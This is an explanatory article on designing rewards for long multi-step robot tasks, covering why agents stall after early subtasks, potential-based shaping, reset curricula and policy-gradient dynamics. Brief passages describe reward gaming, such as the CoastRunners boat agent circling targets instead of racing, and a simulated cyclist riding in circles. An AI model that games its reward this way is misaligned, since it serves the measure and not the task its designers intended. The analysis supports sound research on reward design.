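# Reward specification for long-horizon tasks: why agents neglect later steps, and rewards structured by subtask

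## The failure and the terms needed to describe it

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the software that controls a robot arm, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring more reward. Reward specification means choosing the reward for every situation the agent may meet, and it gets harder as tasks get longer. On a task with several ordered steps, an agent can learn the first step or two, keep collecting reward there, and never finish the task.

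Furniture assembly is a convenient example. *FurnitureBench* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is a set of assembly tests for real robots, using 3D-printed parts that imitate IKEA products. In One Leg, one of the simpler tests, a single arm attaches one leg to a tabletop. This takes about 500 time steps, or fifty seconds at ten steps per second. The task has five parts, and the conditions below are the ones human judges applied when *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) used it to test a reward-learning method.

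| Subtask | When it counts as complete |
|---|---|
| 1. Pick up the tabletop | The gripper's tips touch one surface of the tabletop |
| 2. Push it into the corner | The tabletop's nearest corner lies close to the right edge of a fixed obstacle |
| 3. Pick up a leg | The gripper holds the leg securely and lifts it |
| 4. Insert the leg | The leg sits in one of the screw holes and the gripper has let go |
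| 5. Screw it tight | The leg is fully attached to the tabletop |

According to Kim and colleagues, earlier methods that learned a reward from demonstrations often put too much weight on picking up the leg and neglected inserting and tightening it. An agent that follows such a reward has little reason to continue past the step in the third row.

### Policy, return and reward

A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses its actions. In One Leg, the policy receives the arm's position and images from two cameras, and it outputs a small gripper movement ten times a second. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the starting arrangement of the parts to success, failure or a time limit. A *rollout* is the recording of an episode run by a policy.

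Reinforcement learning does not try to raise the reward at any single moment. It tries to raise the *return*, the sum of rewards over the episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the start, r₁ the reward one time step later, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. On long tasks, small changes in γ greatly affect how much late rewards count. Kim and colleagues set γ to 0.996 for One Leg, so a reward of 1 at step 500 is worth about 0.13 at the start of the episode. With γ at 0.99, another common choice, the same reward is worth less than 0.007.

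A *sparse reward* is nonzero only when the whole task succeeds. In One Leg, it is 1 when the leg is tight and 0 at all other times. A *dense reward* gives a signal at most time steps. It might rise as the gripper nears the leg, and later as the leg nears the hole.

A *demonstration* is a recording of somebody doing the task properly. For FurnitureBench, people steered the arm with a virtual-reality controller and used a keyboard for the fine rotations needed for screwing. *Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to copy the actions in such recordings, without using a reward. Demonstrations can also be used to train a *reward model*, a network that computes the reward from observations of what the robot is doing. A *subtask* is one of the ordered parts of the task, here one row of the table, and the *subtask index* is the number of the current row.

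### Why one reward at the end rarely suffices

A sparse reward is hard to get wrong, but the agent learns nothing from it until it has completed the whole task once. An untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random. Suppose random movement completes each subtask once in a hundred tries, given that the previous subtask is complete. The arm would then complete all five subtasks once in ten billion episodes. Every other episode returns zero, whether the arm never touched the tabletop or left the leg half a turn from tight.

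Demonstrations improve these odds, though not always by enough. In *RoboLongR*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran 18 long tasks in a simulator, including emptying a dishwasher and stacking cups. On the nine tasks whose steps depend most strongly on one another, policies that only copied demonstrations succeeded in 8.2% of trials. Reinforcement learning with a sparse reward reached 7.1%, so 200,000 time steps of practice per task brought no improvement.

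There are exceptions. In *From Imitation to Refinement*, Ankile, Simeonov and colleagues (2024) cloned a policy for One Leg from 50 demonstrations in simulation. They then froze that policy and trained a second, smaller network to correct each of its movements, using only a sparse reward. Success rose from 54% to 98% with small variations in where the parts began, and from 26% to 76% with larger ones. This probably worked because a policy that already finishes a quarter or half of its attempts receives the final reward often enough to learn from it. In *DIA*, Sohal, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached 82% on One Leg in simulation, also by improving a cloned policy with reinforcement learning.

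The most striking exception, *AlphaNIST* (Zhang, Akinola and colleagues, 2026), used no demonstrations. *AlphaNIST* trained one policy in simulation on 20 small-part assembly tasks, such as threading nuts and inserting pegs. The policy earned a reward of 1 when a part came within a millimetre of its final pose and nothing for partial progress, apart from a small penalty for violent movement, yet it reached a 98.2% success rate. The choice of starting states and the number of parallel simulations made up for the missing guidance. Many episodes began with the part already in the gripper or partly assembled, so the end was only a few movements away, and training favoured starting states from which the policy succeeded only some of the time. In a later evaluation, the success rate was 38.6% with about a thousand simulations running in parallel and 97.4% with about 256,000.

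Zhang and colleagues also tried a dense reward, adding terms that rewarded bringing the gripper close to the part and turning the part the right way. It did worse at every scale they tested, reaching 77.4% at the largest. This is good evidence against adding generic hints to a reward, but weaker evidence against rewards organised by subtask, because the added terms were the same at every step of the task.

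None of this transfers easily to a physical robot. Nobody can return a real table leg to a half-screwed position a quarter of a million times, and practice on hardware is slow. Kim and colleagues gave their real arm 150 episodes of practice on One Leg. With so few episodes, the agent needs feedback before the end of the task.

### From hand-written rewards to learned ones

The traditional answer is for an engineer to write a dense reward by hand. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) prints in full one such reward for a robot that opens a cabinet door, taken from ManiSkill, a widely used collection of simulated manipulation tasks. The code is more than 100 lines long and measures, among other things, the distance from hand to handle, the angle of the grip, and the speed and position of the door. Each measurement needs its own scaling and cut-off values, more than 20 in all. ManiSkill's developers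 told Mu, Liu and Su that the reward took over a month to develop. The task has three stages, two fewer than One Leg.

Writing rewards by hand takes effort, and people often get them wrong. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, design a reward for a toy problem in which an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to spend as many time steps as possible without hunger, but it cannot eat while thirsty. The designer chooses only four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

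Even so, 53% of the participants submitted a reward whose best policy was not the intended one in at least some layouts of the grid. One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, being hungry and thirsty was worst, and the other two combinations lay in between. The best policy under the resulting reward was to stand at the water and drink forever, because each step spent hungry but not thirsty earned 0.3, and walking to the food risked thirst and its penalty. Most participants (83%) similarly ranked situations by how good they looked, while only 30% remarked that the agent would add up the rewards.

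The other finding is *overfitting*, which here means tuning a reward so closely to one training set-up that it fails in another. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one standard learning algorithm. In separate computer experiments, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.07. The study covers a single problem in a toy grid, so the results may not carry over to robots. But a reward with four numbers should be easier to get right than one with twenty, so longer rewards probably do no better.

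The work of coding rewards by hand explains the interest in reward models, which replace most of that coding with demonstrations, videos or a few labels. DrS and Kim and colleagues' method, REDS, both use subtask labels. But learning the reward does not remove the error that participants made in the grid study. Training still sums the model's outputs over the episode, and scores that look sensible frame by frame can add up to a total that rewards the wrong behavior.

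### What a stall is, and three ways to get one

A *stall* is a failure in which an agent completes an early subtask and stays there instead of finishing the task. In One Leg, the arm might pick up the leg and hold it in the air until time runs out.

An agent can have a low success rate without having stalled. Heo and colleagues trained a policy for One Leg from recorded demonstrations, and in ten trials it picked up the leg every time but failed to insert it in six. Insertion needs precise alignment, and a slight miss can push the parts into positions that the demonstrations never showed. The policy may have been trying to insert the leg but lacked the skill. A stalled agent has settled on not going further, for any of three reasons.

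**Stopping partway earns the most reward.** If holding the leg earns reward at every time step and finishing ends the episode, holding it for a long time can earn more than screwing it in tightly. The agent has then learned the wrong task well, as with the drinker in the grid. Learned rewards can have the same fault. Chen and colleagues give their agent a score between 0 and 1 at each step for how far along the task appears to be, end the episode at success, and add no bonus for finishing. They acknowledge that this can favour a long, high-scoring, unfinished attempt over early completion. Whether it does so in a given task depends on which of the two has the higher return.

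**Training gets stuck although finishing earns more reward.** Here the reward is sound, but training fails to find the behaviour that earns the most. An agent that holds the leg collects a steady reward. Its first clumsy attempts at insertion drop the leg and lose that reward, so training steers it back to holding, and it never practises insertion long enough to reach the larger reward for finishing. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, policies trained on a single task almost never learned to thread the smallest nut or insert the thinnest peg, with success at or below 0.3% from random starting positions. The policy trained on all 20 tasks together learned both under the same reward. The single-task failures came mostly from the difficulty of grasping such small parts, so they are not stalls in the strict sense, but they show that training can fail even when the reward is not at fault.

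**The reward model is inaccurate in the later subtasks.** In this case the designers intended to reward progress, but the network measures it poorly. Kim and colleagues plotted the output of VIPER, an earlier method that rewards an agent when its video looks likely to a video-prediction model, for a recording of One Leg. The reward was lower in the later subtasks, and they say this causes agents to stagnate in the early ones. Their own model also has difficulty detecting screwing, a later step, because a leg looks much the same before and after a quarter-turn. The reward can also be too high. Chen and colleagues describe a robot that should open a drawer, put an object in and close it. Closing the empty drawer produces nearly the same final image, so a model that relies on that image may reward the robot even though it never put the object in.

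These categories can overlap. If a faulty reward model gives less reward for insertion than for holding, stopping may be the best policy under that reward, just as if an engineer had chosen bad reward values. The two cases differ in where the mistake was made, and therefore in what can fix it.

A rough way to tell whether the reward or the training is at fault is to compare the returns of a successful demonstration and a stalled rollout under the reward the agent actually received. If the stalled rollout has the higher return, the reward is suspect, and the next step is to check whether the designers intended those reward values or the model's errors produced them. If the demonstration has the higher return and the agent still stalls, the fault is more likely in training. The check is rough because a slow demonstration may have a lower return than a quick one would.

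Each of these problems needs a different remedy. A reward that favours stopping needs different amounts or a different rule for when it is given. An agent stuck in training needs better exploration, more demonstrations, or episodes that start closer to the end of the task. A model that misidentifies insertion needs better labels, examples of failure, or a memory of what happened earlier in the episode. The wrong remedy can do harm. For example, if holding the leg brings the most reward, better exploration only helps the agent learn to do that sooner.

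## When stopping early earns the most reward

We can calculate whether a robot arm earns more reward by holding a table leg or by trying to screw it in. Suppose the arm has just picked up the leg. It can keep holding the leg and collect a reward of r at every time step, with no time limit. Or it can try to screw the leg in, which takes n steps and earns nothing along the way. The attempt succeeds with probability p, and success earns a single reward of R and ends the episode. After a failure, the arm can earn nothing more.

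Holding brings r + γr + γ²r + …, which adds up to r/(1 − γ). The attempt brings R after n steps with probability p, so its expected return is pγⁿR. Stalling therefore wins when

r/(1 − γ) > pγⁿR

Suppose r = 0.25, γ = 0.99, n = 50 and p = 1, so the arm never fails. The left side is 25 and γ⁵⁰ is about 0.605, so R must exceed about 41 before finishing earns more than stopping early. An engineer who sets the reward at 0.25 for a quarter of the work and 1 for all of it has made R too small by a factor of about 40. If the arm succeeds only half the time, R must exceed about 83.

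The relevant p is the success rate of the best policy the arm could learn, which may be much higher than a half-trained arm's.

Changing the discount factor does not solve the problem. With γ at 0.996, the value Kim and colleagues used for One Leg, the required R rises to about 76 because an endless stream of small rewards is worth more. With γ at 0.9, it rises to about 485 because a reward 50 steps away is worth almost nothing. Even the best choice of γ, near 0.98, requires an R of about 34. This sensitivity may partly explain why Booth and colleagues' ranking of reward functions changed so much with the discount factor.

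Relaxing the other assumptions helps only a little. If the arm keeps earning 0.25 per step during the attempt, R must exceed 25. If a time limit leaves only 100 steps, R must exceed about 26.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early case, in which an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for advancing around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way around the track, yet scored on average 20% more than human players. Its score was also higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally, so circling was the correct strategy for the reward the designers had specified.

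### Three ways to pay for progress

Many learned reward models output a *progress score*, written Φ here, which estimates from 0 to 1 how much of the task is done. Designers can turn the score into a reward in several ways:

- **Paying the score.** The agent receives Φ(next state) at every step.
- **Paying the change.** The agent receives Φ(next state) − Φ(current state).
- **Potential-based shaping.** The agent receives a separate reward for success, plus γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), and Φ counts as zero once the episode is over.

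Suppose the arm holds the leg at Φ = 0.8 with 100 steps left. If it tries to finish and succeeds, the score rises to 1 and the episode ends. If it fails, it drops the leg, and the score falls to 0 and stays there. The table assumes that γ = 1 and that the attempt takes no time. The separate success reward in the last row is 1.

| Reward | Hold to the end | Succeed | Fail | Trying beats holding when |
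|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying the score | 80 | 1 | 0 | never |
| Paying the change | 0 | 0.2 | −0.8 | p is above 0.8 |
| Potential-based shaping | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 | p is above 0 |

Rewarding the agent with its score at every step gives the stall inequality again, with r = 0.8 and R = 1. RoboLongR's reward has this form. It favors stalling partly because success ends the episode and stops the reward. If the episode continued after success with a reward of 1 per step, finishing would earn about 100, and trying to finish would be worthwhile for any success probability p above 0.8.

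Rewarding the change in progress stops the arm from collecting reward by holding the leg, but it also penalizes the arm for dropping the leg. If the arm succeeds with probability p, its expected return from trying is 0.2p − 0.8(1 − p), or p − 0.8. An arm that would succeed in 70% of attempts therefore gets a higher expected return by never trying.

Potential-based shaping gives the same reward as the row above it for success and for failure, and differs only in the reward for holding. With γ at 0.99, each step at Φ = 0.8 gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.008. When the episode ends, Φ falls to zero and the arm loses whatever remains of the 0.8. The arm loses its credit for picking up the leg whether it drops the leg or holds on to it, so it can't protect that credit by playing safe.

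Some designers keep rewarding states that look right but add penalties for idleness. In *Dejavu*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to correct the movements of a fixed robot policy. Their basic reward is the similarity between the robot's next camera image and the image that came next at a comparable moment in a stored episode. On its own, this would reward a robot for staying still once its view matched well. They therefore added bonuses for increasing similarity and for visible motion, a fixed penalty per step, and a further penalty when the image already matches well but barely changes or improves.

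Removing the idling penalty lowered performance on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, so the penalty seems to help. But the full reward has five weights to set, which brings back some of the hand-tuning that learned rewards were meant to avoid. The progress bonus also doesn't subtract reward when progress is lost, so with badly chosen weights a robot might earn reward by moving back and forth.

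### Does paying the change reward stagnation?

A reward of zero for standing still looks safe enough. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, argue that discounting makes it unsafe. Their argument starts from the return when the reward is the change in score:

G = [Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each score after the first appears twice. Φ(s₁), for example, appears with weight 1 as the next score and with weight −γ as the current one, which leaves (1 − γ)Φ(s₁). Collecting terms gives

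G = −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀). The rest is a constant multiplied by the return from using the score as the reward. Tan and colleagues conclude that the agent maximizes its return by reaching a high score quickly and staying there instead of completing the task, and they call this the "semantic trap".

The algebra is correct for an episode that never ends, but it is not enough to establish the conclusion. A finished task scores 1, more than any earlier stopping point. If an arm at 0.8 is certain to succeed without its score dipping on the way, it gains 0.2 by finishing and nothing by holding, whatever the discount factor.

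Ending the episode at success does not change this. The sum for an episode of T steps also contains the term γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T), which equals what the agent would earn by staying at the final score forever. Tan and colleagues include this term in their derivation, then drop it by letting the episode become infinitely long.

Stagnation does follow when the attempt is risky, as in the table. Tan and colleagues make this narrower claim in their main text, though not in their appendix, when they contrast a safe state with risky routes to completion. The threshold of 0.8 assumes that a failure is final. If the arm can pick the leg up again and return to a reward of 0.8 after 50 steps, then with γ at 0.99 trying is worthwhile when p is above about 0.61.

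A temporary drop in the score can also make stopping early earn more than finishing, even when success is certain. Suppose the arm must put the leg down and grip it differently, so that the score falls from 0.8 to 0.3 before reaching 1. The arm loses 0.5 now and gains 0.7 later. With γ at 0.98, the value Tan and colleagues used on real robots, standing still earns more if the dip lasts 17 steps or longer. The agent will also stagnate if the model scores the finished task lower than the held leg, but that is a fault in the model.

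### Why shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Their theorem starts from any reward and adds

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where Φ, called the *potential*, assigns a number to every state, and γ is the discount factor used in the return. Every policy that is optimal under the new reward is then optimal under the original one, and the reverse also holds. Φ does not have to be a good measure of progress. A bad potential can slow learning down, but it cannot change which policy is best.

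The proof takes the return from the added rewards alone:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. After N steps everything has cancelled except

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is bounded and the episode never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

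The theorem also has a converse, which Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. No other form of added reward is safe in every environment, though other forms can be safe in particular ones.

In a 1998 experiment, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but subtracted nothing when it rode away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, reduces the problem to a row of positions. Each move earns −1, plus a bonus of 3 if it is towards the goal. One move forward and one back then earn 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat them forever. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each position towards the goal, the backward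 move loses a further 3 and the pair earns −2.

Ng and colleagues also built potentials from subtasks. In one test, an agent on a grid must collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, which makes five subtasks. Klassen gives the potential as −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subtasks completed and t is a rough estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. Completing a subtask raises the potential by t/5. The agent cannot keep earning this increase, because it must lose the same amount before it can earn it again. The state must include which flags the agent already has, because its position alone does not determine n.

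### The last step of the episode

When an episode ends, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not disappear. It depends on where the agent finishes, so it can change which policy is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first yields 1000γ and entering the second yields 100 + 10γ, so the agent earns more by entering the state with no original reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

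His remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode stops, including when a time limit stops it. The same state keeps its ordinary potential when the agent merely passes through it. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that shaping takes back each potential at the next step, so a potential in the last state would never be taken back. A learned score will not meet this condition by itself, because a network that correctly rates a held leg at 0.8 will still do so when time runs out. Bahrpeyma notes that designers have to set the potential to zero explicitly.

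Leaving it out brings back part of the stall. In the example from the table, holding would carry no penalty and success would bring 1.2, so trying would be worthwhile only if p were above 0.4. Discounting lowers this threshold when the time limit is far away. If k steps remain after the attempt, the threshold is 0.4γᵏ. With γ at 0.98, that is about 0.27 for 20 steps and less than 0.01 for 200.

Setting the final potential to zero also has a drawback. If the only original reward is for reaching the goal, every episode from a given start that misses the goal has the same return, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out. An arm that nearly tightened the leg gets the same total reward as one that never touched it. That paper's shaping method deliberately keeps the final potentials and gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy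 unchanged.

Shaping can still help when the totals are equal, because most learning algorithms also use the reward at each step. Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 result by Eric Wiewiora for simple agents that keep a table of each action's value in each state. For these agents, adding the shaping reward has the same effect on learning as filling the table with the potential Φ at the start. The potential acts as a first guess that experience can correct, and how much it helps depends on the guess and the algorithm.

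*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found that a humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based rewards than with ordinary shaping rewards, though the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to how strongly the designers weighted them. Müller and Kudenko found that, with neural networks, adding a constant to the potential everywhere measurably affected how well shaping worked, although in theory it should change nothing important.

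### Robo-Dopamine's test on real robots

Tan and colleagues used potential-based shaping with a learned progress score. Their reward model compares camera images from before and after a movement and estimates how much closer the robot has come to finishing, or how much ground it has lost. One human demonstration adapts the model to a new task. The reward is

r = r_gold + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

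where r_gold is a sparse reward of 1 for completing the task.

On three real-robot tasks, the full system had an average success rate of 85.0%, compared with 41.3% without potential-based shaping. Tan and colleagues report that the agents trained without shaping learned to reach "good-enough" states and stopped there. Both versions used the same reward model, so this is direct evidence that the form of the reward can cause a stall.

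The result does not show which form of reward is responsible, because Tan and colleagues do not specify whether the second group received the score itself, the change in score, or the change plus a success reward. In the example from the table, trying would never be worthwhile under the first form, and would be worthwhile only with p above 0.8 under the second and above 0.4 under the third, so robots could stall under any of them. The average also covers only three tasks, with no measure of how much results varied between training runs.

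On ten simulated tasks, final success rates were nearly equal, at 81.0% with shaping and 79.9% with a sparse reward, but shaping reached 80% of its final level after 395 episodes, compared with 560 for the sparse reward. This fits the theorem, under which shaping may speed up learning but does not change the best policy. On eight real tasks the gap was much larger, with success rates of 95.2% with shaping and 68.0% with a sparse reward. The theorem does not predict a gap of that size, but training on a real robot usually stops long before it finds the best policy.

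The 41.3% is lower than the 68.0% for sparse rewards, so a badly formed dense reward may be worse than a sparse one. But the two figures come from different sets of tasks, and the three tasks were probably harder than average, since the full system also did worse on them.

Tan and colleagues prove their guarantee only for episodes that never end, and their formula makes no exception for the last step. With γ at 0.98, this probably matters little when the time limit is far off, for the reason given above. Their progress score depends on earlier images as well as the current one, which is harmless as long as training subtracts the same number it added one step before. Bahrpeyma warns that the scores no longer cancel if a system stores old experience and later recomputes only one of the two with an updated model.

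The success reward is a more serious weakness. To let robots train without constant human supervision, Tan and colleagues set r_gold to 1 whenever the learned score reaches 0.95, so the same network supplies both the guidance and the success reward. The theorem still holds, but it preserves the best policy for reaching a score of 0.95, which may not be the best policy for completing the task.

Suppose the model gives a progress score of 0.96 to a table leg that is half a turn from tight. The arm collects its success reward there and the episode ends. Tightening the leg fully would only delay the reward, so the best policy is to stop half a turn early, whatever the choice of potential. The remedy is to take r_gold from something other than the progress score, such as a person's judgement or a sensor that measures whether the leg is tight.

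## When finishing earns more but training still stops early

An arm can stall even when the reward for finishing is higher than the reward for stopping. The stall inequality uses the success rate of the best policy the arm could learn, but training has to improve the policy the arm has now. An arm that has only just learned to hold a part usually fails at the next step.

### Holding a brick instead of stacking it

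In an early example from DeepMind, *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds. At every step, the arm could earn 0.125 if its fingers were around the first brick, 0.25 if it was holding the brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1.00 if it had stacked the brick. Stacking early therefore earned reward for the rest of the episode.

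An arm that lifts the brick at step 20 and holds it to the end earns 130 × 0.25 = 32.5. If it instead starts lowering the brick at step 30 and has it stacked by step 40, it earns 10 × 0.25 + 110 × 1 = 112.5, even with no reward during the lowering. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, stacking is still worth about three times as much as holding.

Popov and colleagues nevertheless saw agents that would not stack, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward started. The brick probably drops below the 3 cm threshold shortly before it connects with the other one. They saw this failure while still designing the reward, so the reward amounts may have differed from the final ones.

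The gap matters because a half-trained arm rarely gets across it. From step 30 onwards, holding the brick earns 120 × 0.25 = 30. An attempt earns 110 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails and the arm cannot recover the brick. Without recovery, trying is therefore worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 30/110, or about 0.27. An arm that succeeds once in twenty tries earns an average of 5.5 from trying, compared with 30 from holding. If it can pick up a dropped brick and be holding it again by step 60, the threshold falls to about 0.09, which is still above this arm's 0.05 chance of success.

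Popov and colleagues' algorithm trained one network to estimate the return from each action and a second to choose actions with high estimates. It explored by adding random noise to the arm's movements. When the noise makes the arm lower the brick, the arm usually loses its grasp and gets a lower return. The first network then lowers its estimate for that movement, and the second shifts toward other movements. The arm practices stacking less, so its success rate stays below the threshold.

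Popov and colleagues compared four rewards and trained ten agents for each condition. They also tried starting some episodes with the brick already in the gripper.

| Reward | Every episode starts with both bricks on the table | Some episodes start with a brick in the gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking only | No progress | No progress |
| Grasping and stacking | Learned to grasp, very slowly | Some agents learned the full task |
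| Reaching, grasping and stacking | Learned to grasp sooner, but got no further | Better than without the extra starts |
| All three, plus rewards for distance | Learned the full task | Learned faster and more reliably |

The distance terms in the last row rise smoothly from 0 to 0.125 as the fingers approach the first brick, and from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick approaches its place on the second. They make holding more attractive, because an arm that holds the brick just above its target can earn almost 0.5 per step. This raises the threshold for a risky attempt from 0.27 to about 0.55. The distance terms probably worked because they brought the brick to where a small movement could stack it, so the chance of success rose more than the threshold did.

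Some other failures had different causes. One agent flipped the brick instead of lifting it because the designers had measured the brick's height at the wrong point, so flipping earned the grasping reward. This was a fault in the reward rather than in training. Other agents learned grasps unsuitable for stacking.

### Starting episodes partway through the task

As in *AlphaNIST*, an arm that starts with the part in its gripper can practise the last step without having to grasp it first. But in the first row of the table, agents rewarded only for stacking still failed to learn the full task when they started either with both bricks on the table or with one in the gripper. Popov and colleagues then added starting states between these two. They let a previously trained controller work on the task for a random number of steps, then handed control to the learning agent. With these starting states,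 every agent learned to stack robustly within a million time steps, using only the stacking reward. Without such help, learning the full task took up to ten million.

The method needs a controller or a person who can already do the task, but not a simulator that can restore arbitrary states. A million steps is still a lot of practice for a physical robot. At this experiment's 50 steps per episode, that is 20,000 episodes, compared with the 150 that Kim and colleagues gave their real arm.

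OmniReset, a newer system, generates starting states without a demonstrator (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026, *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*). Some episodes start with the gripper in a random position, some with it near the object, and some with it holding the object in mid-air. Others start with the object partly assembled, which the system arranges by placing the object in its final position and pushing it slightly out of place. Training draws equally from these groups and uses one general reward for every task, which combines a bonus for success with terms for distance and smooth movement.

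In simulation, OmniReset reached success rates of 95.0% at inserting a peg, 93.9% at screwing in a table leg and 89.6% at inserting a drawer. During training, its policies first succeeded from nearly finished states, then from progressively earlier ones until they could complete the task from the beginning. Yin and colleagues also gave three other methods 100 successful demonstrations each. These methods learned to finish from states near the goal but struggled to complete the whole task when the objects' starting positions varied widely. Two of them already started episodes partway along the demonstrations, so the range of starting states seems to matter as well as their closeness to the goal.

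Transfer to a real robot was less successful. Policies that worked from camera images completed 85.4% of peg insertions, 56.4% of table-leg trials and 15.4% of drawer insertions. The image-based policies also did much worse than the originals on two of the three tasks in simulation, so part of the loss came from replacing exact object positions with images.

*Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* (Wong, 2026) tests the effect of starting states more directly. The method saves the simulator's state whenever the agent completes a subtask. It then estimates where progress breaks down and starts 30% of episodes just before that point. The reward and the learning algorithm stay the same, so any improvement must come from the choice of starting states.

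In one task, a simulated arm had to reach a cube, grasp it, lift it and hold it near a target. With ordinary starts, 7 of 16 training runs ended with a success score above 15%, compared with 14 of 16 under Wong's method. Nine of the ordinary runs still scored near zero partway through training, and none recovered. Wong does not report whether those agents were holding the cube or had failed to grasp it, so they may not all have stalled.

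Practice on later steps can also go wrong. In a task where the arm opens a drawer, Wong's method raised the median success score from 73% to 81% but left the mean almost unchanged at 70%, because a few runs scored very low. Those runs did well from the saved states but poorly from the normal starting position. Wong suspects they had learned narrow solutions that worked only from the saved states. Starting half the episodes partway through lowered the mean to 55%. Always starting with the hand at the closed drawer lowered it to 60%, though that difference could be due to chance.

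### Why a likely, mediocre result attracts training

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how rewarding a partly successful result can delay learning. The theory concerns *policy gradient* methods, which are commonly used to train language models and directly adjust a policy's probabilities to raise its expected reward.

In the simplest version, the policy makes one choice from a fixed list of outputs. Each output y has an adjustable score, and a higher score gives it a higher probability, written π(y). The probabilities come from the *softmax* function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. The *advantage* of an output is its reward minus the policy's current average reward:

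A(y) = r(y) − V

Under policy gradient, the score then changes at the rate

π(y) × A(y)

A high-reward output therefore gains little probability if the policy rarely produces it, while a mediocre output can gain probability much faster if it is better than average and the policy already produces it often.

Suppose a policy chooses between finishing, holding and dropping a part. The rewards below come from a simulation by Shang and colleagues, though their version had five outputs.

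| Output | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Rate of change of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Hold | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Drop | 0.45 | −1 | −1 | −0.45 |

The average reward is 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.45 = 0, so each action's advantage equals its reward. Finishing has the largest advantage, but the score for holding rises eight times as fast. Under these equations, by time 8 the policy holds about 93% of the time and finishes less than 3% of the time. The probability of finishing has fallen even though finishing always had the highest reward.

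It recovers very slowly. Once dropping has become negligible, let π be the probability of finishing. The average reward is then 0.8 + 0.2π, which gives finishing an advantage of 0.2(1 − π) and holding an advantage of −0.2π. Multiplying each by its probability shows that the two scores move apart at a rate of 0.4π(1 − π), and the probability of finishing rises at a rate of

0.4π²(1 − π)²

At π = 0.1 this is about 0.003, and at π = 0.01 it is about 0.00004, so a policy that finishes one time in ten improves about 80 times as fast as one that finishes one time in a hundred.

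In the example, the probability of finishing falls to about 1% and does not reach 50% until after time 500. If holding earns −1, the same as dropping, the probability reaches 50% at about time 8. Shang and colleagues call some reward errors beneficial because the policy can learn to finish sooner under a reward that wrongly treats holding as no better than dropping than under one that values holding correctly.

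Their main theorem makes this precise under several assumptions:

- There is one best output, one mediocre output with a reward above zero, and a group of bad outputs that share a reward of zero or less.
- The outputs have no features in common, so raising the score of one does not directly change the score of another.
- Training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps.
- The best output starts with a sufficiently small probability q. The bad outputs together start with a probability between 0.05 and 0.1 times the mediocre reward, which is 4% to 8% if that reward is 0.8.

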